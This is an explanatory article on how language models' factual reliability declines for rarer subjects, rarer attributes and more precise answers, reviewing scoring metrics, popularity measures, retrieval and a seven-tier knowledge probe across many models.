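# How the factual reliability of language models falls as questions get deeper and more specific, and how to measure it

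## What makes a factual question deep, and how answers are scored

Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to write replies. Many people now use these chatbots to look things up, but the models answer questions about well-known things far more reliably than questions about rare subjects, minor details or specialist matters. The depth of a question is how far it lies from common knowledge. Researchers study how reliability falls with depth by asking a model questions of different depths and marking its answers.

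Anyone who has seen a postcard of San Francisco can probably name the Golden Gate Bridge. Fewer people know that it opened in 1937, and fewer still that Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer. The same questions are harder to answer about the Bridge of Oich, a small suspension bridge in the Scottish Highlands, designed by James Dredge, a brewer from Bath, and dating from 1854. The wording hardly changes and the answers are again a year and a name, but most people have never heard of the bridge, let alone of Dredge.

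In that example, both the detail requested and the fame of the bridge changed. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains why fame does not make every detail easy. Texts name a famous bridge thousands of times, but only a small fraction of them give the year it opened.

### The components of depth

Li writes a fact as a triple (e, a, v) of an entity, an attribute and the attribute's value, as in (Golden Gate Bridge, opening year, 1937). The value must be one that nobody could derive from other facts, such as the year the bridge opened. A long multiplication may be difficult, but it is not deep in this sense, because a model can calculate the answer.

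Entity popularity is how often people write about e, the subject of the question. Researchers usually have to estimate it, because counting mentions across billions of words of training text takes a lot of computation, and the developers of several models have not released that text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA test, uses monthly Wikipedia page views. Other researchers use links between pages, citations, or the number of web documents that mention the subject.

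*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses such scores to divide entities into three groups. It ranks the entities from most to least popular and adds up their scores from the top. The entities that make up the first third of the total are the head, those that make up the next third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. When popularity is measured by votes on the film database IMDb, for example, the head holds 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million.

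Attribute rarity, which concerns the attribute a, is how rarely texts state a particular fact about a subject, however famous the subject is. One example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI built to be hard for its own GPT-4 models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a SimpleQA question about when Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold. Underwood is very famous, but few people have had any reason to write down that date.

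The same question asks for the day, month and year, so it also involves answer precision, a property of the value v. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer when Barack Obama was born. Li's arithmetic shows roughly how much more information the finer answer requires. If an institution's founding year must fall between 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 possibilities, and picking out one takes about 9 bits of information (log₂ 500 ≈ 9), where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. By the same calculation, the century takes between 2 and 3 bits, and the exact day takes more than 17. A coarse answer is also much easier to guess correctly.

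Specialist content is material that people learn through training in a field and that general writing seldom covers. It is not tied to any one part of the triple. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tried to write questions that only an expert in the field could answer. One of them asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. The human body is a very popular subject and the answer is a small whole number, yet few people without anatomical training would know it.

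*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) treats specialist content as a separate dimension, not just a form of rarity, although it considers low frequency the common factor behind every kind of knowledge that models hold poorly. Its reasons are that low frequency is necessary but not sufficient, and that specialist fields also contain procedures and tacit know-how that practitioners rarely write down.

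The components can vary independently. The Underwood question has a famous subject, a rare attribute and a precise answer. The question of which country the Bridge of Oich is in has an obscure subject, but it asks for one of the first things any text about a bridge would give, and the answer is coarse. In ordinary use the components often occur together, since people who ask about obscure subjects tend to want particular details. A tester who wants to know which component causes errors therefore has to vary one and hold the others fixed, for instance by asking for the opening year of thirty bridges of decreasing fame, or for the century, the year and the day on which a single bridge opened.

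### Closed-book questions and their three outcomes

Tests of depth mostly ask closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its own parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. A model with a search engine might find the date of the Bridge of Oich on a web page, and its score would then depend partly on the search engine. The term "closed-book" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who compared the task to an exam taken without books or notes in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*.

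A reply to such a question can be correct, wrong or an abstention. Usually a second language model, the judge, decides which by comparing the reply with an answer key. Wei and colleagues illustrate their definitions of these outcomes with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The key is Wout Weghorst. A reply is correct if it contains the whole key and nothing that contradicts it. Naming Virgil van Dijk is wrong, and so is naming Weghorst while adding, with some hesitation, that van Dijk may have scored too. They mark a reply as not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, as when it says "I don't know" or suggests looking the match up online.

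Answers at the wrong level of detail are hard to score, and deep questions make them more likely. If a question asks for Obama's full date of birth and the model replies "1961", the definitions of Wei and colleagues count the reply as not attempted, because it is incomplete but contradicts nothing. Jackson and colleagues have a fourth category, partially correct, for accurate answers that lack the required detail, such as 25 when the key is 24.8. Yona and colleagues would accept the year as correct and record that it is less informative than the full date. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) class incomplete answers as "incorrect" and answers too vague to make a factual claim as "not attempted", so a bare year could plausibly fall into either category. Two tests can therefore score identical replies differently, and the difference will tend to be largest where the questions require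 the most precision.

The number of abstentions also depends on the instructions. Sun and colleagues tell the model to reply "unsure" when it lacks confidence, and Jackson and colleagues tell it that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Without such an instruction, the same model may well guess more often.

### Three scores from the same replies

Let c be the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong answers and a the number of abstentions. Three scores follow:

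Accuracy = c / (c + w + a)

Error rate among answers = w / (c + w)

Hallucination rate = w / (w + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The error rate among answers is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which is what a user reading an answer would want to know. Wei and colleagues report its complement, "correct given attempted". The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model fails to get right, and is the share of them that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Jackson and colleagues define it this way, with partially correct answers added to the denominator, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of their test, keeps this definition.

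OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports SimpleQA results for two models that show the differences. The models are gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5's reasoning model, and o4-mini, an older small model. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't show what models can do in late 2026.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
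| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate among answers | 26 / 48 = 54% | 75 / 99 = 76% |
| Hallucination rate | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but over a thousand questions it would give 750 wrong answers, compared with 260 for the newer model. It would attempt 510 more questions, getting 20 more right and 490 more wrong. Because a ranking by accuracy alone would still put o4-mini first, some testers subtract points for wrong answers.

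Neither model does well when scored by the share of its answers that are wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini declines to answer most of the questions, but more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. Its advantage is mainly that it answers less often, and a user would still have to check every answer.

Published hallucination rates need care because the term has at least three meanings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) divides wrong answers by all questions, as do Sun and colleagues, which gives 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides by attempted answers only. This is the same as the error rate among answers, and would give 76% and 54%. The formula above gives 99% and 33%. o4-mini has the higher rate each time, but the highest figure for gpt-5-thinking-mini is about double the lowest. The choice of denominator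 will always affect the rate for a model that abstains often.

Bang and colleagues also object to treating every false answer as a hallucination. They reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's training text or with the material in the prompt. If a model's training text ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date, but they would not call it a hallucination. The distinction is reasonable, though hard to apply when the training text is secret. The three scores above don't make this distinction, because they only compare replies with an answer key.

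Each score can also mislead on its own. A model that answers every question and gets 95% of them right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains on the questions it gets wrong. A model that always abstains is useless but has a hallucination rate of zero, and its error rate among answers is undefined because it gives no answers. Reporting the three raw shares avoids most of these problems, because readers can calculate any of the scores from them.

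### The reliability curve

Each of these figures summarizes a whole test. To see the effect of depth, a tester divides the questions into bands, or strata, by a measure such as the subject's page views, and scores each band separately. Plotting accuracy and error rate against that measure gives the model's reliability curve. Dividing questions into only head, torso and tail gives a curve with three points. Bang and colleagues use ten bands, based on how central each Wikipedia page is in the network of links.

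If the bands are equal in size, a model that gets 60% right in every band has the same average as one that gets 95% right in the head, 70% in the torso and 15% in the tail. The average also depends on the mix of questions, so a tester can raise it by adding head questions without changing the model.

The curve needs the error rate as well as accuracy, since the two don't necessarily change with the hallucination rate. For example, a model might answer 94 of 100 head questions correctly and 2 wrongly, and abstain on 4. On 100 tail questions, it might answer 25 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstain on 50. Its hallucination rate is one third in both bands, so by that score it is equally good at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. But one in 48 of the answers it gives to head questions is wrong, compared with one in two for tail questions.

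## How accuracy falls as the subject of a question gets rarer

Much of what researchers know about how accurately language models answer questions on rare subjects comes from three studies from 2022 and 2023. All three asked models thousands of short closed-book questions and compared accuracy on common and rare subjects, but they measured rarity differently. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured it by counting documents in the models' training text. It was also the only one of the three to test experimentally whether rarity causes the errors.

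### Counting the documents behind an answer

Their method requires models with public training text, so they mainly used BLOOM, an open model family with up to 176 billion parameters, and the smaller GPT-Neo family. To estimate how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to a question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. Searching for one particular sentence would miss most of the documents that state the fact, because writers can word it in many ways.

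The count has three steps:

1. An entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, goes through every training document. "Alighieri" and "Dante" then count as the same person. For each entity, the researchers store a list of the documents that mention it. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. The same program goes through each question together with its accepted answers. If there are several answers (Florence, City of Florence, Italy), the researchers keep the entity that occurs most often among them. From the question, they keep the entity that shares the most documents with that answer.
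3. They compare the two lists and count the documents that are on both.

They attributed counts of zero to linking errors and dropped those questions, so their results don't cover facts that are absent from the training text.

A document can also contain both names without stating the fact. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, a count of 30 includes about ten documents that give the answer.

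Even with this noise, accuracy rises steeply with the number of matching documents. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the biggest BLOOM model got 25% right when about ten documents matched and more than 55% when about 10,000 did, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. The curve had a similar shape on Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, though accuracy was lower overall.

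The researchers also counted documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer. Across all the questions, accuracy rises with both counts. But among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicts accuracy. A famous subject helps mainly because texts about it are more likely to mention the answer too.

### Removing the documents and retraining

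Questions about rare facts might be harder for some reason other than rarity. Kandpal and colleagues first checked this against human raters, who did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. The raters had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their results show that the questions are not hard to understand, but don't show whether people would know the answers without the text.

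The retraining experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They took 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold band of document counts, deleted every matching document from C4, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, and the difference between them was small.

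The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model had less training overall, which made it slightly worse in general. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the documents, would have separated the effect of less training from the effect of losing the matching documents. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop concentrated on the questions with the most matching documents. The experiment is good evidence that models learn these answers from the matching documents. The evidence is weaker for questions with few matching documents, where the first model had little accuracy to lose, and the experiment doesn't show how much extra documents would improve accuracy on rare facts.

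Kandpal and colleagues also asked whether larger models would solve the problem. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98). They extended this line and calculated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human raters or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, 10¹⁵, and the estimate varies with the models and questions used. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and a model with 10¹⁸ parameters would be more than five million times the size of the largest.

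### Page views and guessable answers

At about the same time, *When Not to Trust Language Models* measured a subject's popularity more simply, by its Wikipedia page views. Its PopQA test has about 14,000 questions made from facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The facts cover 16 relations, such as author, director and country, and a fixed template turns each fact into a question, for example "Who was the director of [subject]?"

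Most subjects in Wikidata are obscure, so a random sample would have contained too few famous ones to compare. PopQA's designers therefore favored subjects whose names appear more often in a small sample of C4. Their selection rule excludes any subject whose name doesn't appear in that sample, so PopQA leaves out some of the rarest subjects.

GPT-3 davinci-003, the best of the ten models on this test, answered about 35% of the questions correctly. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly was about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. The smaller model's correlation is probably weaker because it gets so few answers right even for famous subjects.

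Accuracy also depends on which relation a question asks about. It was fairly low and depended strongly on the subject's popularity for questions about directors, authors and occupations, but it was often high and depended much less on popularity for countries and sports. Many of the answers about countries and sports are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and a model that always answers "red" to questions about color will sometimes be right. EntityQuestions, an older test of the same kind, includes questions whose subject contains the answer, such as one asking for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce. On its questions about capitals, accuracy falls as places become less popular, then rises again for the most obscure ones.

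Models may also favor famous names when they guess. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied widely when only the popularity of the wrong options changed. If models also favor famous names when there are no options to choose from, they will get some questions right merely because the answer is famous, and part of the relationship between popularity and accuracy will come from guessing.

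On PopQA, larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. For the 4,000 least popular, GPT-Neo got 15% right with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, while davinci-003 got 19%. These results are even less encouraging than the BLOOM line, which rose steadily.

### The same comparison across films, books and research

Sun and colleagues extended the comparison beyond Wikipedia, with 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge. They sorted subjects into head, torso and tail by popularity, measured by votes, ratings, citations, a scholar's number of works, or the number of facts in a database, depending on the source. They used each question template equally often in all three bands, so a difference in accuracy between the bands can't come from asking for different attributes.

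The table gives their results for two models as percentages of all questions. The last column instead gives the percentage of answers that were wrong, calculated from their figures.

| Model and band | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
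| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.4% | 86% |

Accuracy fell for both models, but the share of wrong answers went down for GPT-4 and up for Llama 2. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was better at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly. It abstained much more often in the tail, while Llama 2 abstained about equally often in every band. The answers that the models did give still became less reliable, and GPT-4 got almost half of the tail questions it answered wrong.

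The averages combine fields with very different results. GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of questions about films in the head, 55% in the torso and only 11% in the tail. For academic subjects, the figures were 16%, 11% and 4%, so it was only slightly more accurate on the best-known academic subjects than on the most obscure films. For books, it did slightly better in the torso than in the head.

The low academic scores are less surprising because the head for academic articles has more than 1.8 million entries, over 2,000 times as many as the head for films, and most people have heard of none of these articles. When asked where the researcher Josef Kittler received his doctorate, for example, GPT-4 named the University of Surrey instead of Cambridge. Even in the most popular tenth of the academic head, it answered only 25% of questions correctly and abstained on 60%. Because "head" means popular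 within a particular source, head scores for films and research are not comparable.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the general-knowledge questions by how many facts in the database use the same relation. This made little consistent difference to accuracy. GPT-4 got 43% right on common relations and 37% on rare ones, but ChatGPT did slightly better on the rare ones. The researchers note that models can understand most relations from their names, and that facts with rare relations often concern famous subjects.

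This is weak evidence about attribute rarity, because how often a database uses "chief engineer" across all its entries is a poor guide to how often texts name the chief engineer of a given bridge. The comparison is also uneven, with 522 questions on common predicates and 8,610 on rare ones.

### How well popularity measures reflect training text

The document counts come closest to measuring what a model encountered in training. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia after labeling the mentions of every entity in it, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. The models' accuracy on PopQA correlated better with the number of passages that mention both subject and answer than with page views or counts of the subject or the answer alone. The trend was similar for models trained on more than Wikipedia.

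| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | Texts that mention both subject and answer | Whether the text states the fact; indirect mentions, unless someone labels them |
| Exact text matches | Repetitions of the same wording | The same fact in other words |
| Page views | Readers' interest in the subject | How much people have written about it, and which attributes they mention |
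| Links | Pages that refer to the subject | Repeated mentions on a page, and most text outside Wikipedia |

Counting mentions by searching for names is unreliable because a name like "Buffalo" may refer to a city, a football team or an animal. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for all of an entity's known names, ignoring capitalization, as few as 27% of the passages they found were relevant, compared with at least 97% for their labeled text.

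Searching for exact sentences, by contrast, finds too little. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a different punctuation mark is enough to hide a copy, and that the public search index for the OLMo 2 models leaves out text from the last stage of their training. Exact counts are therefore a minimum. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) instead counts any sentence that contains both entities. This probably produces fewer false matches than counting whole documents, but it misses facts that a writer spreads over two sentences.

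Page views and links are much easier to collect, but they don't always agree. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures for rivers, natural disasters and car models. Page views on the English Wikipedia correlated at about 0.7 with incoming links for disasters, and with the number of edits for cars. English and Chinese page views for the same disasters correlated at only 0.16, so a disaster that looks obscure from English page views may be well known to Chinese readers. Link counts are also biased, because Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention of a subject in an article.

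When a model's training text is secret, researchers may be able to count documents in a public collection instead. Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts across five collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that are rare in one tend to be rare in the others. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) uses counts from the open Dolma collection to study two newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It is unknown how much these models' training text overlaps with Dolma.

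Counts of facts in open training text show the same pattern as the earlier curves. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that an OLMo model recalls it correctly. This figure is not directly comparable with the correlation of 0.4 on PopQA, which relates page views to individual right or wrong answers, because single answers vary much more than probabilities.

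All these results are correlations, and frequency doesn't explain everything. Gottesman and colleagues found that their largest model learned some facts that appeared only a few times in training and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times. It also did better on common facts when the text named both entities explicitly instead of using a pronoun or a nickname.

### Giving the model something to read

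If rare subjects are difficult because the model has seen too little about them, giving it a relevant text should help. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained each answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and the models then did better on rare facts than on common ones. They still improved at every level of rarity when an ordinary keyword search supplied the text instead, though the search was somewhat less likely to find the right text for rare facts.

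Search can also make answers worse. On PopQA, davinci-003's accuracy rose from about 34% to 41% when it received one paragraph from a search system called Contriever. The paragraph corrected the model's answer to 17% of the questions but spoiled a correct answer to another 10%. It contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and in only 14% of those where it hurt. In the harmful cases, the paragraph was often about someone else with a similar name. For example, the model correctly named the director of the film *Black* without the search, but answered incorrectly when the search returned an article about a director called Noel Black.

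Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the unaided davinci-003 on the 4,000 least popular ones. For popular subjects, davinci-003 often did as well or better without retrieval. The researchers therefore tried searching only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold, set separately for each relation. The best version, which also used background passages written by the model, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike.

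Later work suggests that retrieval reduces the effect of rarity without removing it. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that neural search systems have difficulty finding texts about some rare entities. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system with access to retrieved text answered questions about subjects shown in pictures. It got 74% right for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41% for those with fewer than 100. In about a quarter of the failures the researchers examined, the subject was missing from the collection the system searched.

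The researchers attribute the gap to the collection because a second system had a nearly identical gap. That argument is weak, since both systems might also have had trouble recognizing obscure subjects in pictures.

### What still holds for newer models

Recent studies using PopQA don't give a full curve of accuracy against subject popularity for the strongest models. Gottesman and colleagues tested small open models. OLMo-2-1B got 74% right when the subject and answer often occurred together in the study's Wikipedia text, but only 14% overall. *KARLA* (2026) uses only the 1,399 PopQA subjects with fewer than 100 weekly page views. That is a sensible way to test a retrieval method, but it doesn't show how accuracy falls as subjects get rarer.

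Larger models are still less accurate on rarer subjects. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write about 3,000 subjects and checked each statement against Wikipedia. For rivers, Wikipedia supported 74% of the statements about well-known ones and 50% of those about obscure ones. The figures were 88% and 63% for disasters, and 77% and 63% for cars. The small Llama model they tested fell further, from 58% to 25% on rivers.

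The true size of GPT-5's fall in accuracy is uncertain, because Wikipedia covers obscure subjects in less detail and may not contain support for a correct statement about them. When the researchers added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, the gap between famous and obscure subjects shrank by almost half in all three groups, mostly because scores for famous subjects fell. More evidence shouldn't make true statements less well supported, so the small model that checked them probably made mistakes.

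Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, give an example of such errors in a newer model. They asked three models to state every fact they could about the Donald L. Conner House. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 gave five facts but none of those three details. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and put the house in the wrong town.

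*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence from short questions. The study compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of its Wikipedia pages, and counted a fact as known only if the model could answer several differently worded questions about it. Among the facts that Gemini 3 Pro appeared to have stored, it knew 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones when it answered immediately. When it could reason before answering, the figures rose to about 96% and 83%, and the gap shrank from 21 points to 12.5.

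These results make the early predictions about model size look too pessimistic. The rarely viewed pages in this test differ from the tail of PopQA and the rare facts in Natural Questions, and many subjects have no Wikipedia page. But Gemini 3 Pro cannot have anywhere near 10¹⁸ parameters, which would take up a million terabytes even at one byte each. The BLOOM line described one family of models with similar training, and it could not account for later changes in training or the benefit of reasoning before answering.

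## Seven levels of obscurity tested on 201 models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, whose current version dates from July 2026, comes closer than the PopQA studies to a full reliability curve for recent models. Li asked 201 models, ranging from one with 135 million parameters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the same 1,400 questions. The questions are divided into seven tiers, from common knowledge to facts that hardly any model gets right. Accuracy falls steeply from the first tier to the last, but part of that fall is due to the test's design, because questions are assigned to tiers based on how models answered them.

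### How a question gets its tier

Each tier has 200 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the 1,400, nearly all for the easier tiers because it rarely produced harder ones. Another 557 use facts from Wikidata, mostly about institutions and places such as universities, museums, bridges and towns. Another 345 are about computer scientists whose citation counts vary widely. Li wrote the remaining 97 by hand or took them from earlier versions of the test.

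Each question about a computer scientist asks for the person's field of research and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. A model that gets only the field right usually receives half credit. If the question asked only for the field, a model that had never encountered the name could often get full credit by guessing a popular one.

Six landmark models of increasing capability determine the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if Qwen 3 32B answers it correctly and the next smaller landmark, Qwen 2.5 7B, does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

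The last column of the table shows the average rise in each tier's accuracy, in percentage points, when an open model has ten times as many parameters.

| Tier | Smallest landmark that answers correctly | Example | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 |
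| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion parameters) | The founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | The water into which the Bolshaya Khopa, a Russian river, flows | 2.2 |

### Accuracy from tier 1 to tier 7

Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so a model's score in a tier is its accuracy, apart from the half credits. Its overall score is the average of the seven tiers. The results below leave out 89 questions that Li later found faulty, mostly because several people or places share a name. The table gives percentages for six models, none of which is a landmark.

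| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99 | 99 | 81 | 57 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 89 | 64 | 23 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 91 | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 72 | 22 |

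All six models score almost perfectly in the first two tiers. Llama 3.1 8B starts to fail in tier 3, while GPT-5.5 Pro still gets 94% right in tier 5, then 72% in tier 6 and 22% in tier 7. On a test with questions only from the first three tiers, the last four models would score nearly the same, although their tier 6 scores range from 23% to 72%.

Tier 6 also separates other strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 58% right, GPT-5 44% and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning, 38%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 46% when it reasons before answering but only 16% when it doesn't, so these figures depend on more than the facts a model has stored.

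Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score in tier 6, 94%, but only because the tier leaves out questions it can't answer. Li therefore excludes it from the comparison of leading models, along with the rest of the Gemini 3 family, which probably shares its advantage.

In the first version of the test, every model scored close to zero in tier 7 because the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer and then raised any negative tier score to zero. A model with 22 right answers and 76 wrong ones out of 100 would get −54, which becomes 0. Without the penalty, the median model scores about 8% in tier 7 and the best score 22% to 28%. The tier contains facts that six particular models missed, and a later model could learn them, so it isn't a ceiling.

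Still, accuracy in tier 7 is a poor measure of knowledge. SmolLM2-360M, a model with 362 million parameters, scores 18%, the same as GPT-5.4 Pro. The smaller model almost never abstains and gets the other 82% wrong, so it is probably guessing. Some of the questions are easy to guess, such as which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Nine others are in the wrong tier, including one about a computer scientist that 64% of the models answered correctly.

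GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 have similar accuracy in tier 7, but GPT-5.5 Pro gives wrong answers to 76% of the questions and Fable 5 to only 20%.

### Why the average rises in a straight line

As models get larger, accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

Tᵢ(N) = Lᵢ / (1 + exp(−kᵢ(log N − mᵢ)))

N is the number of parameters, Tᵢ is the accuracy in tier i, Lᵢ is the upper limit that accuracy approaches, and kᵢ is the steepness of the curve. The midpoint mᵢ is the logarithm of the model size at which accuracy reaches half of Lᵢ. Accuracy is low for models far below that size, rises quickly around it, and then levels off.

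Each tier makes up a seventh of the overall score, so a tier that goes from 0% to 100% adds about 14 points to that score. Each tier is still rising when the one before it levels off. If the midpoints of these rises are fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the rises add up to nearly a straight line.

The curves also explain the differences between the slopes in the first table. Tier 1 rises by only 7.2 points per tenfold increase in size because even very small models get most of it right. Tier 7 rises by 2.2 because hardly any open model is large enough to do well there. Tiers 3 and 4 are steepest because most of their rise happens within the range of sizes that Li tested. The seven slopes average 15.9 points, which is the slope of the line for the overall score A, with N in billions of parameters:

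A = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

This gives 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion. Across 93 open models from 19 developers, the line has an R² of 0.910, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Li left out some open models that abstain excessively or seem to have lost knowledge in later training. A separate analysis of 100 open models had a looser fit, with an R² of 0.815. The line has to level off before accuracy reaches 100%.

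Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word they process. Their total number of parameters predicts their scores better than the number used per word (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), as one would expect if the facts are spread across all the experts.

The difference is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the number of active parameters varies little among these models, which by itself lowers R². When they compared how well each count predicted the size of a model left out of the fit, the total parameter count did only modestly better.

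### How much of the fall is built in

Under the sorting rule, a landmark model should answer every question up to its own tier and none beyond it. The six landmarks should therefore score from one seventh to six sevenths, or 14%, 29%, 43%, 57%, 71% and 86%. They actually score 17%, 34%, 47%, 55%, 74% and 86%.

A straight line through the expected scores of the five open landmarks rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase in model size, close to the 15.9 for all 93 models. So the slope mostly reflects the number of tiers and the spacing of the landmarks' sizes. Landmarks closer together in size would have given a steeper line. The 16-point figure is useful for comparing models on this test, but it is not a general rate at which models gain knowledge.

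The sorting also creates artificial drops. Kimi K2.5, the landmark model for the boundary between tiers 5 and 6, falls from 92% on tier 5 to 21% on tier 6. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has almost the same overall score but isn't a landmark, falls only from 78% to 44%.

Li dropped the questions that broke the order, on the grounds that such questions usually have ambiguous answers. Many probably do, but dropping them also makes the pattern look even more regular. Four of the landmarks are Qwen models and the other two come from different companies with different training text, so some of the dropped questions may concern facts that a smaller model happened to learn and a larger one did not. Removing those questions would hide real irregularities in what models know.

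A high tier doesn't always mean an obscure fact, either. The Battle of Hastings is in tier 3, although 1066 is one of the best-known dates in English history. The rule puts it there because Qwen 2.5 7B got it wrong.

Questions that are hard for the landmarks are generally hard for other models too, so the tiers aren't just a record of the landmarks' lucky and unlucky answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy falls from 97% to 1% across the seven tiers, whereas it would be about equal in all of them if they reflected only luck. Most of the 88 open models that aren't landmarks also score close to the line. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted it from the rest, the R² was 0.907.

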